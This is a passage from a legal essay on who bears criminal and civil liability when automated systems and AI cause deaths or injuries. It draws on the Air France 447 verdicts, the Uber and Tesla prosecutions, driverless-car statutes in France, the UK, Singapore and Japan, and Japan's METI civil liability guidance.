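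The lists also differ in how closely the faults are linked to the crash, which probably mattered. The missing stall procedure and the poor training concern what the pilots did in the last four minutes, so they are fewer steps from the crash than, say, a delay in ordering new probes.

The appeal court found that a stall procedure "would have allowed" the crew to react properly, but a crew that is able to react properly can still fail to, so this finding does not fully remove the first court's doubt. Still, bad training always causes harm through somebody's mistake. If every such mistake left the cause uncertain, a company could hardly ever be guilty of training people badly, which seems a good reason to prefer the appeal court's approach. The same problem will arise with any AI system that hands control back to a person when it gets into difficulty, because the developer's carelessness will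 often cause harm through the mistakes of a person taken by surprise.

### Prosecutions of drivers and safety drivers

The pilots of flight 447 were dead. After a road accident, the person at the wheel has often survived and is easy to charge.

On 29 April 2018, a Tesla on the Tomei Expressway near Tokyo hit a group of people who had stopped after an earlier collision, killing Yoshihiro Umeda, a 44-year-old motorcyclist. The driver had dozed off while Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering and controlling the speed. When the vehicle in front changed lanes, the Tesla accelerated. The driver's lawyers blamed the system, but in March 2020 the Yokohama District Court convicted the driver of negligent driving and imposed a three-year prison sentence, suspended for five years. The judges found that the driver was negligent before the collision, in continuing to drive after feeling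 sleepy. That would be negligent in any car, so Autopilot made little difference to the verdict.

Six weeks before that accident, an Uber test car had killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was not watching the road. Police said she was streaming a television show on her phone, but her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

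The Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Only Vasquez was charged, however. In 2019 a prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. California prosecutors likewise charged only the driver after a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in Gardena in 2019 and killed two people. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation.

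In 2012 a driver near Aschaffenburg, in Bavaria, had a stroke at the wheel and lost consciousness. The car would probably have left the road, but its lane-keeping system steered it back, and it continued into a village, where it killed a young woman and her child. Nobody was criminally liable. The driver could not have foreseen the stroke, and the argument for clearing the manufacturer rests on what German lawyers call permitted risk, the principle that society accepts a useful product's remaining danger as long as its maker does what can reasonably be expected to limit it. German criminal law also does not apply to companies, so a prosecutor would have needed to find a careless individual at the manufacturer.

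Eric Hilgendorf, a German criminal lawyer, uses the lane-keeping case to show that an assistance system can save many lives and still cause a death that would not otherwise have happened. The lane-keeping system and Autopilot in the Tomei case both kept operating after the driver had stopped paying attention, but only one of the drivers had a warning that this was about to happen.

### The retribution gap

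John Danaher's *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) starts from the claim that people who suffer a serious wrong want someone punished for it. As machines do more, they will cause more of the harm, and people will look for somebody to punish. A robot cannot deserve punishment, and Danaher thinks its makers often will not deserve it either. This mismatch is the retribution gap. Unlike Matthias's responsibility gap, it also depends on a desire to punish that persists when nobody deserves punishment. Danaher fears that courts will find scapegoats, or that people will lose faith in the law if courts do not. He also notes that people who want less retribution in criminal law might welcome the gap.

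Flight 447 supports the first part of this. Air France had already compensated families, and the 2023 court held both companies responsible in civil law, but the families' lawyer Alain Jakubowicz said, "We were waiting for the word 'guilty'." After the 2026 verdict, some Brazilian families were still disappointed that no executives faced charges, according to Airways. The case gives less support to the second part. The appeal court found ordinary carelessness by companies that knew about a fault and dealt with it too slowly. Many deaths involving AI will probably involve similar carelessness, at least while firms are still learning to test these systems.

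Matsumiya gives a better reason to expect a real gap. Japan had 2,839 road deaths in 2020, nearly all of them traceable to a driver's mistake. If automated cars cut the number to 2,000 and were perfectly built and maintained, nobody would be to blame for the remaining deaths. Matsumiya thinks that people would find such a product eerie, and that the acceptable number of deaths would have to be far below 2,000. Very few fatal accidents in Japan now count as nobody's fault, so the public has had little practice in accepting them. Matsumiya may well be right about how people will react, but following the argument could mean delaying a technology that would save more than 800 lives a year.

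Another worry is that punishment will fall on whoever was closest to the accident. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. She used Flight 447 as one of her examples years before the conviction. The Uber case fits the description best. Vasquez was careless, but her job was to watch a road for hours while a machine drove, which people are known to do badly. The firm that designed the job was not charged. The Tomei case fits less well, but Matsumiya's account of a 2018 Japanese police report suggests that the pattern could last. The police assumed that a properly working automated system does not cause accidents, and mainly expected to charge drivers who missed a warning to take over.

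In France, by contrast, the appeal court found the two companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News. That wording is strange, because a trained crew held the aircraft in a stall until it hit the sea. French law allows a death to have several causes, so the court could have convicted both companies without calling them solely responsible. The pilots' union, SNPL (2026), had joined the case because it considered it unacceptable to hold the pilots alone responsible, and it welcomed the verdict.

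### Prosecutors and accident investigators

The BEA states at the front of its report that it investigates only to improve safety and does not apportion blame or liability. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation takes the same approach. Both exclude blame because an engineer who could go to prison over a design decision has good reason not to discuss it, which makes it harder to learn how to prevent another crash.

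Matsumiya makes the same point from the constitutional right to silence. In Japan, the state cannot threaten people with punishment to make them tell investigators about events that could lead to charges against them. One solution is to promise them immunity and then require them to cooperate. For automated vehicles, Matsumiya wants accident investigation firmly separated from prosecution, because many of their accidents will have unfamiliar causes. Under this proposal, insurance would compensate victims. Japanese courts can currently make some use of accident reports in criminal trials.

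The best-known evidence that fear of punishment keeps people quiet comes from Denmark, which in 2001 protected aviation staff who reported their own mistakes. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group of aviation safety specialists, says that Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year before the change and more than 900 in the first year after it. These reports concerned incidents, and the protection did not cover accidents. It is reasonable to expect that fear also keeps people quiet after a fatal crash, when they have much more to lose, but the Danish figures do not prove it.

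In 2006 Japanese police arrested an obstetrician at a hospital in Fukushima Prefecture over the death of a woman during a caesarean section. The arrest caused an outcry among Japanese doctors, many of whom argued that it would drive people out of obstetrics. A court acquitted the obstetrician two years later. Since 2015 Japan has had a separate system for investigating unexpected deaths in medical care, which is meant to prevent such deaths, not to assign blame.

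Flight 447 offers mixed evidence on whether a criminal inquiry hinders a safety investigation. The two ran alongside each other, and the BEA still published a detailed report with 41 safety recommendations about three years after the crash. But the most important witnesses were dead, so the case provides little evidence about whether pilots talk freely when they might face charges. At the 2025 trial, the prosecutor criticized Airbus for giving the court information in fragments, which is how one would expect a defendant to behave. Airbus said that it had always cooperated.

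Families' groups argue that only a trial establishes who was responsible. They are right that the alternatives leave things out. The BEA's list of events leading to the crash covers mostly what the crew did or failed to do, and some civil claims ended in settlements for undisclosed amounts. The trials brought the companies' earlier discussions about the probes to public attention. Danièle Lamy, who lost her son and leads the victims' association, said that the 2026 verdict had "rehabilitated" the pilots.

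The families may not have needed a conviction for this. The first court acquitted the companies, but it described their negligence in public and held them responsible in civil law. French law has allowed this since the Fauchon reform separated criminal from civil fault. The BEA had also made recommendations on training, cockpit design and the handling of incident reports. Analysts quoted by Insurance Journal thought the conviction was unlikely to change regulators' views of the crash. It came 17 years after the accident, too late to improve safety on the flights that soon followed.

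Much of the conflict between prosecution and investigation concerns individuals. An engineer who cannot go to prison has less reason to keep quiet. Prosecuting companies for ordinary carelessness, and people only for serious fault, would therefore allow both a public verdict and a fairly frank investigation. France has ended up close to this arrangement, although the Fauchon law had other aims. The arrangement will not solve the problem completely, because a company that expects a trial will have its lawyers sit in on the interviews.

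### The pedestrian and missed-tumour cases

If the taxi operator and the developer in the pedestrian case were as careful as the facts suggest, neither has committed an offence in France or Japan. A French operator would still have reason to worry. Investigating judges found no case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but both were convicted seven years later. The appeal court convicted Air France over its pilots' training, even though the BEA had found, according to AVweb, that the training met regulatory standards. Lawyers for the pedestrian's family would search the fleet's records for near misses and ask how seriously the firm had rated each one and whom it had told. If they found something, causation would be easier to prove than it was for flight 447, because there was no pilot between the software and the victim.

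In Japan, the operator cannot be a defendant under Article 211. Prosecutors would need to find an engineer, a manager or perhaps a remote supervisor who could have foreseen this kind of collision, and the acquittals after Amagasaki and Fukushima suggest they would struggle. A citizens' panel might force a trial anyway. Several countries have passed special statutes for driverless cars, and such a statute can change who the defendant is in either country.

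The missed-tumour case is harder to prosecute. If the patient survived, the charge is negligent injury rather than homicide. Foreseeability is easy to prove in a general sense, since the hospital knew that the model would miss some tumours. Avoidability is harder to prove, because the obvious alternative was to rely on doctors, who would have missed more. Causation is also a problem, because French criminal courts require a certain causal link, and a delay that only reduced the patient's chances will often fall short of that.

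A case becomes possible if a doctor who was supposed to check the model's result approved it without looking. In France, a doctor who fails to catch a disease is usually an indirect cause of the death, so a prosecutor would have to prove a serious fault. To convict the hospital, the prosecutor would only have to prove ordinary carelessness, such as managers giving doctors no training in how the model fails. In Japan, prosecutors could not charge the hospital under Article 211. The most likely defendant would be the doctor who signed the report, even if the managers had allowed only two minutes for each scan.

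## Statutes that decide in advance who answers for a driverless car

In most prosecutions after a fatal road accident, the defendant is a driver. A driverless taxi has none, and negligence by the people who built or approved it is much harder to prove. France has rewritten part of its road code to deal with this. The United Kingdom has passed an Act, though its main criminal provisions are not yet in force. Singapore has two expert reports but no new offence, and Japan debated immunity for developers but did not adopt it.

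### Where the negligence test breaks down

Some criminal lawyers use the term "negligence failure" for a case in which an AI system causes harm but no one is guilty under the usual elements of negligence, which are risk-taking, foreseeability and awareness.

Anyone who releases a driving system takes a risk, as does anyone who drives to work. Criminal law punishes only unreasonable risks, and the risk of releasing a system that crashes less often than people do is hard to call unreasonable.

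Whether an accident counts as foreseeable depends on how specifically a person must be able to foresee it. Someone who drives with bad brakes can picture the accident fairly well, but the owner of an automated car that misreads a reflection off a rooftop could only have known that something might eventually go wrong. If such vague knowledge were enough for guilt, everyone who used a machine with a known failure rate would be guilty whenever it failed.

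Awareness is hard to prove when the lapses are spread over many people, as on the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. A tester in a hurry or a manager who wants an early launch may have no reason to expect a death six months later. Rebecca Williams, an Oxford law professor, pointed out to a House of Lords committee that people have an incentive not to find out what their system is doing, because the less they know, the more easily they can deny liability.

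One remedy is to require a person in the car to take over when the system has trouble. Prosecutors can then charge that person, who is not always guilty. Like the Uber safety driver, the person may have stopped watching the road, and anyone needs several seconds to understand the situation when the system hands over control. A fair statute therefore has to specify when a person stops being the driver and when they become the driver again.

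### France

The French government amended the road code by ordinance in April 2021, and the new rules have applied since September 2022. A driver normally answers for any offence committed in driving the vehicle. Article L. 123-1 lifts that responsibility while an automated system has "dynamic control", which covers steering, braking, watching the road and reacting to traffic. This applies only if the driver switched the system on within its conditions of use, after it signalled that it was ready.

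The driver must still stay awake, fit and in position to answer a request to take over, and must react to police orders and emergency vehicles. Responsibility returns to the driver when he or she takes control, or when the transition period after a request runs out without a response. In the second case, the system must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as stopping the car. Software cannot owe a legal duty, so in practice this is a design requirement for the manufacturer.

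Under Article L. 123-2, the manufacturer rather than the driver answers for involuntary homicide or injury while the system is driving within its conditions of use. The prosecutor must still prove fault under Article 121-3, which the courts also applied to Airbus and Air France, so a manufacturer that took normal care has a complete defence.

Some French lawyers think the driver's immunity only confirms what a court would have decided anyway. That is probably right for fatal crashes, since a driver who properly relies on an approved system is hardly careless. The immunity matters more for offences like speeding, where the court does not usually ask how careful the driver was.

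The French article makes the vehicle's manufacturer the defendant. This works well when the carmaker writes its own software, but less well for a robotaxi if one company built the car and another the driving system.

### The United Kingdom

The British *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides the driver's role between a person and up to two companies. The person is the "user-in-charge", who sits where they could take control of an authorised vehicle while its self-driving feature is on, but is not controlling it. Under section 47, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. The user-in-charge still has other duties, such as being fit to drive and having insurance.

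The Act largely follows a 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. The Commissions distinguished monitoring from receptivity, using the example of a fire alarm. Office workers don't monitor the alarm, but they are expected to notice when it rings. Similarly, a user-in-charge need not watch the road but must respond to a clear signal to take over. The Commissions criticized the French model for expecting drivers to notice emergency vehicles and follow the terms of use. They thought it unrealistic to expect people to check a long list of conditions before every trip, and wanted the software to prevent self-driving when those conditions weren't met.

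Section 47 also covers a bad handover. Suppose the car swerves into the wrong lane and returns control a second before a collision. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the person at the wheel from liability for what the vehicle did earlier, unless that person's own driving after the handover fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. This addresses the worry that the nearest human will absorb the blame. The protection would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber safety driver, because nobody had authorised the test car to drive itself and her job was to watch the road. The Commissions declined to say how many seconds a handover should last, so this important detail must be decided when each vehicle is approved.

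According to the law firm Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives. A vehicle travelling without a user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator to oversee it. The companies' responsibility is mostly regulatory. The authorities can fine either company, order changes or withdraw its permission, but a dangerous manoeuvre by the vehicle is not in itself a crime by the company.

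The new offences for companies concern information. Under section 24 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or withholds information it had to provide. It has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Transport minister Simon Lightwood, quoted in TaxiPoint, describes the requirement as a duty of candour that also binds senior managers.

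Section 25 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates an aggravated offence for cases where someone dies or is seriously injured. The prosecutor must show that honest disclosure would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and that an incident of that kind then happened. This avoids much of the dispute over causation that divided the French courts after flight 447. A British court would only have to decide the far easier question of whether the missing information pointed to the danger.

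The weakness of this approach is that a company commits neither information offence if it reports a dangerous fault promptly but then takes a year to fix it. Prosecutors could still charge it with corporate manslaughter, but they would have to prove a gross failure in which senior management played a substantial part.

Companies or individuals who avoid the scheme can also commit an offence. Section 53 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* amends older road traffic law to make it a crime to cause a death by using a vehicle that has neither a driver nor licensed oversight.

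Little of this applies yet. Tampering with a vehicle's self-driving software has been an offence since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Companies have been able to get permits for automated passenger services since 15 May 2026, as Digital Policy Alert also records, but the criminal rules for their vehicles are not ready. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, updated to 12 June 2026, still contained provisions without a starting date, and the government aims to bring in the full scheme, including the immunity, in the second half of 2027.

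### Singapore

Singapore's proposals cover all AI systems, not only cars. In 2018 a government-appointed committee reviewing the penal code drafted two offences involving computer programs, each with a maximum penalty of one year in prison and a fine of 5,000 Singapore dollars.

The first offence would punish someone who endangers other people by rashly or negligently making, altering or using a program, even if nobody is hurt. The second would apply to a person who has a program "under their care", meaning lawful authority to use it, stop it or direct its use. If the program is likely to cause injury, danger or public annoyance, that person would commit an offence by knowingly failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The committee meant the second offence for programs that learn new behaviour, whose makers might not have known of the danger.

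Naming whoever can switch the system off seems sensible, since that person can intervene. But the draft does not settle whether "likely" applies to a single trip or a whole fleet. A robotaxi is very unlikely to injure anyone on a given trip, but a fleet of several thousand will almost certainly injure someone within a year. The offence would hardly ever apply to an approved car if a court looked at single trips. If it looked at the fleet, every large operator would have a dangerous program under its care, and each case would depend on what counts as reasonable steps. "Annoyance" is also a very low threshold for a criminal offence.

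The committee advised the government to keep working on a framework but did not press for immediate legislation. It worried that being the first country to act might put off AI companies.

In 2021 a law reform committee of the Singapore Academy of Law, a professional body, rejected the idea of making AI systems legal persons that a court could convict. It also thought the two draft offences left the duty of care too vague. It suggested workplace safety law as another model, under which the party closest to the system, with the means to change it, would have to take every reasonably practicable measure to prevent harm.

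This committee also used the term "user-in-charge", but more broadly than Britain does. A Singaporean user-in-charge could be anyone who supervises an AI system or makes the final decision on what it does. The committee suggested that legislation could require this person to take control in listed situations, such as when an accident closes a road. In Britain, the car must deal with the closure or signal for help.

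Neither draft offence has become law, and parliament left both out of its 2019 overhaul of the penal code. Prosecutors still rely on the general offence of causing death by a rash or negligent act, which carries up to five years in prison for rashness and two for negligence. The usual defence is that the accused took reasonable care. Road trials have run since 2017 under separate rules on permits and insurance, which do not make any particular person answerable for a fatal crash.

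### Japan and the Olympic Village collision

Since April 2023, Japan has let companies run vehicles without a driver if they get a permit and appoint a supervisor, who may work remotely. The legislation left responsibility for deaths to existing criminal law. At a February 2024 meeting, a justice ministry official explained that a death caused by a vehicle without a driver would normally fall under professional negligence (Digital Agency, *Third Meeting of the Sub-Working Group on Examining a Framework*, 2024). Prosecutors would therefore face the same foreseeability test as in the Amagasaki and Fukushima trials. A criminal lawyer named Imai had earlier suggested that a court might treat the remote supervisor as a driver, which would trigger the heavier penalties for negligent driving.

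The Digital Agency, which runs Japan's digital policy, had set up this group of lawyers, engineers and industry representatives in December 2023. Taro Kono, then the digital minister, opened the first meeting by talking about a collision in the Olympic Village. In August 2021, during the Tokyo Paralympics, an automated Toyota bus had hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo competitor, at a pedestrian crossing. His injuries were minor, but he missed his event. According to the minutes in the Digital Agency's *Sub-Working Group on the Study of Social Rules for automated driving vehicles*, Kono said that the search for someone to hold responsible had gone on for an extremely long time and was already making developers hold back. He feared that Japan would lose its own automated driving technology and that its car industry would suffer.

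This is fairly weak evidence that criminal law discourages developers. It is one case, and Kono was passing on what others had said. The bus also had an operator on board, so the case does not show how prosecutors would treat a vehicle without one. It does suggest that a long inquiry can be a burden even when the injury is slight.

Suda, a mechanical engineer at the University of Tokyo who had investigated train derailments and now worked on accidents involving automated vehicles, testified that the committee for those accidents was not independent and had no investigative powers. In recent cases, Suda had been unable to question the people involved. Suda wanted an independent body, a clear statement to witnesses that it was not looking for culprits, and immunity from prosecution under fixed rules. One of Suda's examples was an automated train in Yokohama that ran the wrong way and crashed,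 injuring passengers. The police referred an employee of the manufacturer and that employee's boss to prosecutors.

Other members proposed different versions of immunity. Ochiai thought the law should, in principle, stop punishing individuals for negligence in this field but still punish intentional acts and some regulatory offences. Inadani wanted to use the doctrine of permitted risk to protect developers who met performance standards, and to severely penalize companies that lied to get a certificate or obstructed an investigation. A company that reported problems and reformed itself could get a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the state suspends charges as long as the company keeps its promises.

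### The arguments over immunity

The main argument for immunity is that it could save lives. The Digital Agency told the group that Japan had 2,550 fatal traffic accidents in 2022, and that driver error caused 1,971 of them, or 77%. If fear of prosecution delays a safer technology, more people will die, though nobody can identify which deaths the delay caused. Immunity could also make engineers more willing to say what went wrong after a crash. But immunity would save lives by speeding up development only if prosecution is what holds developers back, rather than the cost or difficulty of the engineering, and the group heard little evidence on that.

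Takahashi, a lawyer who had campaigned for the rights of crime victims, gave four reasons against immunity. Victims would not accept it, it had no parallel in other fields such as medicine, aviation or nuclear power, it might breach the constitutional right of access to the courts, and it offended the public's sense of right and wrong. The first reason reflects how recently bereaved families gained a role in criminal trials. Until December 2008, Japanese courts did not have to tell them the date of the trial, and they sometimes had to win a lottery for a seat in the public gallery. A campaign with more than 550,000 signatures helped them win that role, and immunity would take it away from the families of people killed by driverless cars only 15 years later.

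Takahashi also disputed the claim that criminal law scares developers. Prosecutions over technology are very rare, and Takahashi thought manufacturers were more afraid of recall costs and shareholder lawsuits. Sato, a practising lawyer who was more sympathetic to some protection, agreed that staff at carmakers had faced criminal liability only in extreme cases, such as hidden defects. The Mitsubishi convictions were for ordinary professional negligence, so blanket immunity for negligence could have protected managers who knew that wheels were coming off lorries.

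I think the best argument against a general immunity is that it would do little for honest developers, who are hardly ever prosecuted, and would most help those who conceal a defect. The reply is that an investigation can frighten people even if it rarely ends in a charge. The justice ministry made this worry harder to dismiss by saying that prosecutors decide case by case and could not easily write a uniform standard in advance.

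The ministry also doubted that deferred prosecution would encourage engineers to talk. A prosecutor has to know what happened before offering a deal, so there would still be a criminal investigation, and the people involved would have little reason to speak freely in the first days after a crash. Since 2018, Japan has allowed suspects in certain financial, drug and firearms cases to bargain by helping to prosecute somebody else, but official figures showed only three instances of this.

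Sakamaki, another criminal lawyer, took a position in between. Public anger had pushed up the penalties for road deaths, and Sakamaki thought it almost impossible to reverse this, but considered it logical to protect technical staff from prosecution if they testified to an independent accident investigator. This narrower protection is easier to defend than a general immunity because the public gets information in return, and people who hide defects can be excluded. It would probably require legislation, since, as the ministry pointed out, the police could seize investigators' files even if the investigators promised not to hand them over.

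The group's final report, in May 2024, called for clearer safety standards, to help courts judge whether a developer had been careful, and for a specialist body to investigate accidents. It did not recommend immunity, and Japan has not enacted a criminal immunity since then. The investigation body is still a plan. On 1 December 2026, Nikkei Asia, as relayed by the Chinese site IT Home, reported that the government intended to let the Japan Transport Safety Board investigate crashes of automated vehicles. The transport ministry also plans a bill that would make developers of driving systems responsible for recalls alongside carmakers, for the parliamentary session that opens in January 2027. The government wants 10,000 automated vehicles in commercial service by fiscal 2030, and Waymo plans to start a robotaxi service in Tokyo in 2027.

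A separate government panel began work on liability for AI agents on 24 November 2026, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). The panel's first examples are hotel bookings that an agent fails to cancel and unintended purchases. It may report as early as June 2027.

### The pedestrian case in four countries

No one could still be convicted in the pedestrian case in France, Japan, Britain or Singapore. The French road code names the manufacturer, but the manufacturer was not at fault. In Britain, the taxi has no user-in-charge, and its companies have the right licences and have told the regulator the truth. Singapore's general offence requires rashness or negligence. The countries differ more when investigators find something wrong. The table assumes that the British Act is fully in force.

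| What investigators find | France | United Kingdom | Singapore | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody was careless | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| The manufacturer reported near misses but was slow to fix the cause | The manufacturer, if the delay was careless and certainly contributed to the death | Probably nobody, unless the failure was gross enough for corporate manslaughter | Anyone whose negligence caused the death | An engineer or manager who could have foreseen this kind of collision, but not the company |
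| The manufacturer hid the near misses | The manufacturer, and possibly managers guilty of a serious fault | The company if it was the authorised entity, and possibly senior managers, for the aggravated information offence | Anyone whose negligence caused the death | The managers responsible, as in the Mitsubishi case |

Fujita, a law professor in the Japanese group, raises a harder version of the case in a discussion mainly about defects in civil law. Suppose the taxi has far fewer accidents than human drivers, but hits a pedestrian whom any attentive driver would have avoided. A court could compare what the taxi did at that moment with what a careful driver would have done, or it could judge the program by its overall safety record. The first approach can make an operator liable for an excellent system, and the second can leave the victim with nobody to hold responsible.

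A prosecutor would find it difficult to use the first approach in a criminal case. The program cannot be guilty, and the people who released it decided to do so based on its overall record. If a human had driven that badly, the family would have had a defendant, but with the taxi they may have none. Fujita suggested that the state could guarantee compensation in such cases, but this would not satisfy the wish for a conviction.

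A legislature could close the gap by naming a defendant whether or not anyone was careless. China is considering something like this for traffic violations. According to the Beijing News, a draft law from August 2026 would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations committed while the automated system is driving, unless the company proves that the system had nothing to do with the violation. That is reasonable for running a red light or speeding. For a death, it would mean convicting a company of homicide over an accident it had taken proper care to prevent, when a civil court could order payment without a criminal conviction.

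## How civil courts look for a careless person behind an AI system

In an ordinary negligence claim, a civil court has to find somebody who was careless. Hardly any judgments yet show how to do this when an AI system caused the harm. The most detailed official attempt to work it out is the *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability*, which Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published in April 2026. Uncertainty about liability was reportedly making firms hesitate to develop or introduce AI, so METI asked legal and technical experts to apply existing law to seven invented cases. The guidance does not bind the courts, and METI warns that judges may not adopt its views.

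Under Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code, a claimant must prove much the same things as a Japanese prosecutor in a negligence case: foreseeability, a failure to avoid the harm, and causation. The duty of care depends on what a reasonable person in the same occupation would do, and it is stricter when the danger is greater. This test works well when a person makes a bad decision, but when a model sorts thousands of X-ray images overnight, no person makes a decision about the one it gets wrong. METI therefore divides AI into two classes according to how people use it, and has the court examine different conduct in each.

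### AI that helps a person decide

The first class, "assistive/supportive AI", covers systems that help a person who makes the final decision. METI thinks most current AI belongs here, because the system cannot do the whole job, regulations require a human decision, or somebody needs to check the output for harm to other people's rights. The court asks whether the person took the care that the job requires. Following the AI's advice does not change that standard, although some members of the study group thought a very accurate system might affect it.

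In one invented case, a delivery driver's route-planning system suggests a narrow road. The driver hesitates but is on a tight schedule, so he or she follows the route and runs off the road. METI expects a court to find the driver negligent, because a driver can easily see that a large vehicle does not fit on a narrow road. The employer would have to pay for its driver's negligence. Managers might also be negligent if they had ordered drivers always to obey the system. The developer would probably owe nothing, because it had explained that drivers must check the road themselves.

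The precedent is a 2018 Fukushima District Court decision. A motorist followed a car-navigation system onto a narrow, overgrown road, scratched the car and sued the manufacturers. The court held that the guidance had not caused the scratches. It reasoned that no navigation system can have current information on the state of every road, that the driver was best placed to check the road, and that both the screen and the manual carried instructions to go by actual conditions.

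In the flight 447 case, the Paris appeal court rejected a similar argument, that the pilots' mistakes had broken the chain of causation. METI allows for the Paris court's view, because a developer must explain what its system cannot do. It cites a 2002 judgment against a manufacturer of a blood pump for heart-lung machines, for failing to explain important information. A developer may also have to build in safeguards against risks that users cannot easily foresee or control. So a driver who can see the road is in a weaker position than a pilot whose instruments and training did not make clear what was wrong.

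### AI that takes a person's place

METI calls the other class "dependable/substitutive AI". A system belongs to this class only if it is accurate and safe enough and there is a real need to leave the decision to a machine, for example because people could not handle the volume of work. For now, a system is usually compared with a reasonable person doing the same work. As better systems spread, courts may start comparing it with competing systems instead.

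For this class METI relies on two Supreme Court decisions about cash machines. In a 1993 case, someone other than the account holder withdrew money with a genuine card and the correct PIN. The court let the bank rely on its disclaimer, even though someone with some computer skill could have read the PIN off the card's magnetic stripe. In 2003 the court added that a bank must take care in setting up and managing the whole system to prevent unauthorized withdrawals as far as possible, which includes telling customers clearly that machine withdrawals are possible. The court looked at how the bank had built and run the system because no bank employee approves each withdrawal.

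The cash-machine cases were about whether a bank had paid the wrong person "without negligence", which is a question about debts, not injuries. METI nevertheless applies the same approach to AI. Under this approach, a firm must choose a suitable task and system, add human checks where the system is weak, and watch for declining accuracy. If it does so, it has no further duty to catch every wrong output.

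Suppose an inspection company uses AI to look for metal in X-ray images of handbags. The system finds about 98% of foreign objects of a millimetre or more under set conditions, and sends uncertain images to human inspectors. The combined process is more precise than human inspection alone and takes half the time. In the fourth year, the process misses a two-centimetre cutter blade hidden behind part of a bag, and the blade injures a customer. Under product liability law, the bag's manufacturer would be liable without proof of carelessness. The inspection company would probably not be liable for negligence if it had designed and run the process properly.

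A Tokyo court had already held in 2014 that an inspection firm did not have to find every foreign object, only to be as precise as a person of average attentiveness, who would typically find most of the detectable ones. The study group warned against applying such a lenient standard elsewhere, because the inspector's duties in this example were limited to those in its contract.

Liability therefore depends largely on the AI's class. If the AI only assists, the person who checked its output may be liable for missing the error. If it substitutes for a person, an error within the expected rate may be a pure accident, in which case a negligence claim fails. A court would classify the AI after the injury, using test results that mostly belong to the firms involved. Those firms will want to show that their system was good enough to work alone, and a claimant will find this hard to contest.

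### The warehouse robot

METI also discusses a 300-kilogram robot that carries goods around a warehouse at walking pace and hits a worker. The manufacturer and the warehouse operator are different companies, and the likely result depends on why the robot failed to stop.

| Cause of the collision | Manufacturer | Warehouse operator |
|---|---|---|
| A software bug makes the robot brake too late | Probably liable for a defective design | Probably not liable, because it could not have planned for the bug |
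| The operator neglects maintenance that the manufacturer had explained, and dirt weakens the sensors | Probably not liable if the robot can detect the problem and warn about it | May be liable |
| A worker carries a stepladder sideways, so the camera does not recognize a person, and then steps suddenly into the robot's path | Probably not liable | May be liable if it could have stopped the robots while staff dealt with the problem |

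The operator has a heavy responsibility because it controls the floor, trains the staff and, under Japanese safety law, is expected to assess the risks. It also owes its employees a duty of safety. A court can reduce the damages if the worker was careless, for instance by ignoring the company's procedures. Workers' accident insurance covers some costs, such as medical treatment, so the injured worker doesn't depend entirely on a lawsuit.

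These results do not carry over easily to a driverless taxi, because its operator cannot train pedestrians or close the street whenever something is in the way. METI notes that robots in open spaces encounter children, elderly people and unexpected changes, and may need a more general level of safety.

### When Japanese judges presume negligence

Japanese courts sometimes help claimants who lack evidence by presuming negligence in fact, which means that they infer it from the circumstances unless the defendant gives a good explanation. METI describes several forms:

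- In 1996 the Supreme Court held that a doctor who ignores the precautions on a drug's package insert is presumed negligent if an accident results, unless the doctor had a good reason.
- In 1957 and 1964 it dealt with patients whose injection sites had become infected. It found that the doctor must have been careless in one of a few ways, such as failing to disinfect the needle or the skin, without deciding which.
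- In 1994 the Gifu District Court considered the safety of a planned barrage on the Nagara River. The builder held the technical material, so the court required it to show first that the design was safe.

These presumptions are narrower than the presumption of fault in the ladder of liability rules, which applies to every defendant of a given kind. METI treats them as exceptional because they depart from the principle that claimants prove their case, and it doubts that the precedents can be applied to AI unchanged. It would consider a presumption in special circumstances, such as when life or health is at stake or the technical uncertainty is very high. The package-insert case is probably the easiest to compare with AI, because a hospital that ignored an AI developer's written instructions would be in much the same position as the doctor in that case.

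A claimant can also ask the court to order a company to produce documents. If the company refuses, or destroys them to obstruct the claim, the judge may accept the claimant's account of what they contained. Where other proof would be extremely difficult, the judge may also accept the claimant's version of the disputed fact itself. Companies will often reply that the documents contain trade secrets, and the court then weighs the harm of disclosure against the claimant's need. The study group feared that companies would rather pay claimants than disclose documents, and so would withhold information that could make AI safer.

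### Would a better system have prevented the injury?

The claimant must also show that the carelessness caused the injury. METI imagines an inspection company that used a system that finds 70% of faults when it should have used one that finds 90%. The weaker system misses an object that a reasonable person would have noticed, and somebody gets hurt. METI says it may be hard to tell whether the better system would have prevented this injury, and does not calculate the odds. If both percentages apply to the same set of faults, the better system would find at least two-thirds of those the weaker one misses.

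Take 100 faults. The system in use misses 30 of them, and the better system would have missed 10. The worst case for the claimant is that all 10 are among the 30, because then the better system would have caught only the other 20. Given a miss, the chance that the better system would have caught the fault is therefore at least

(30 − 10) / 30 = 2/3.
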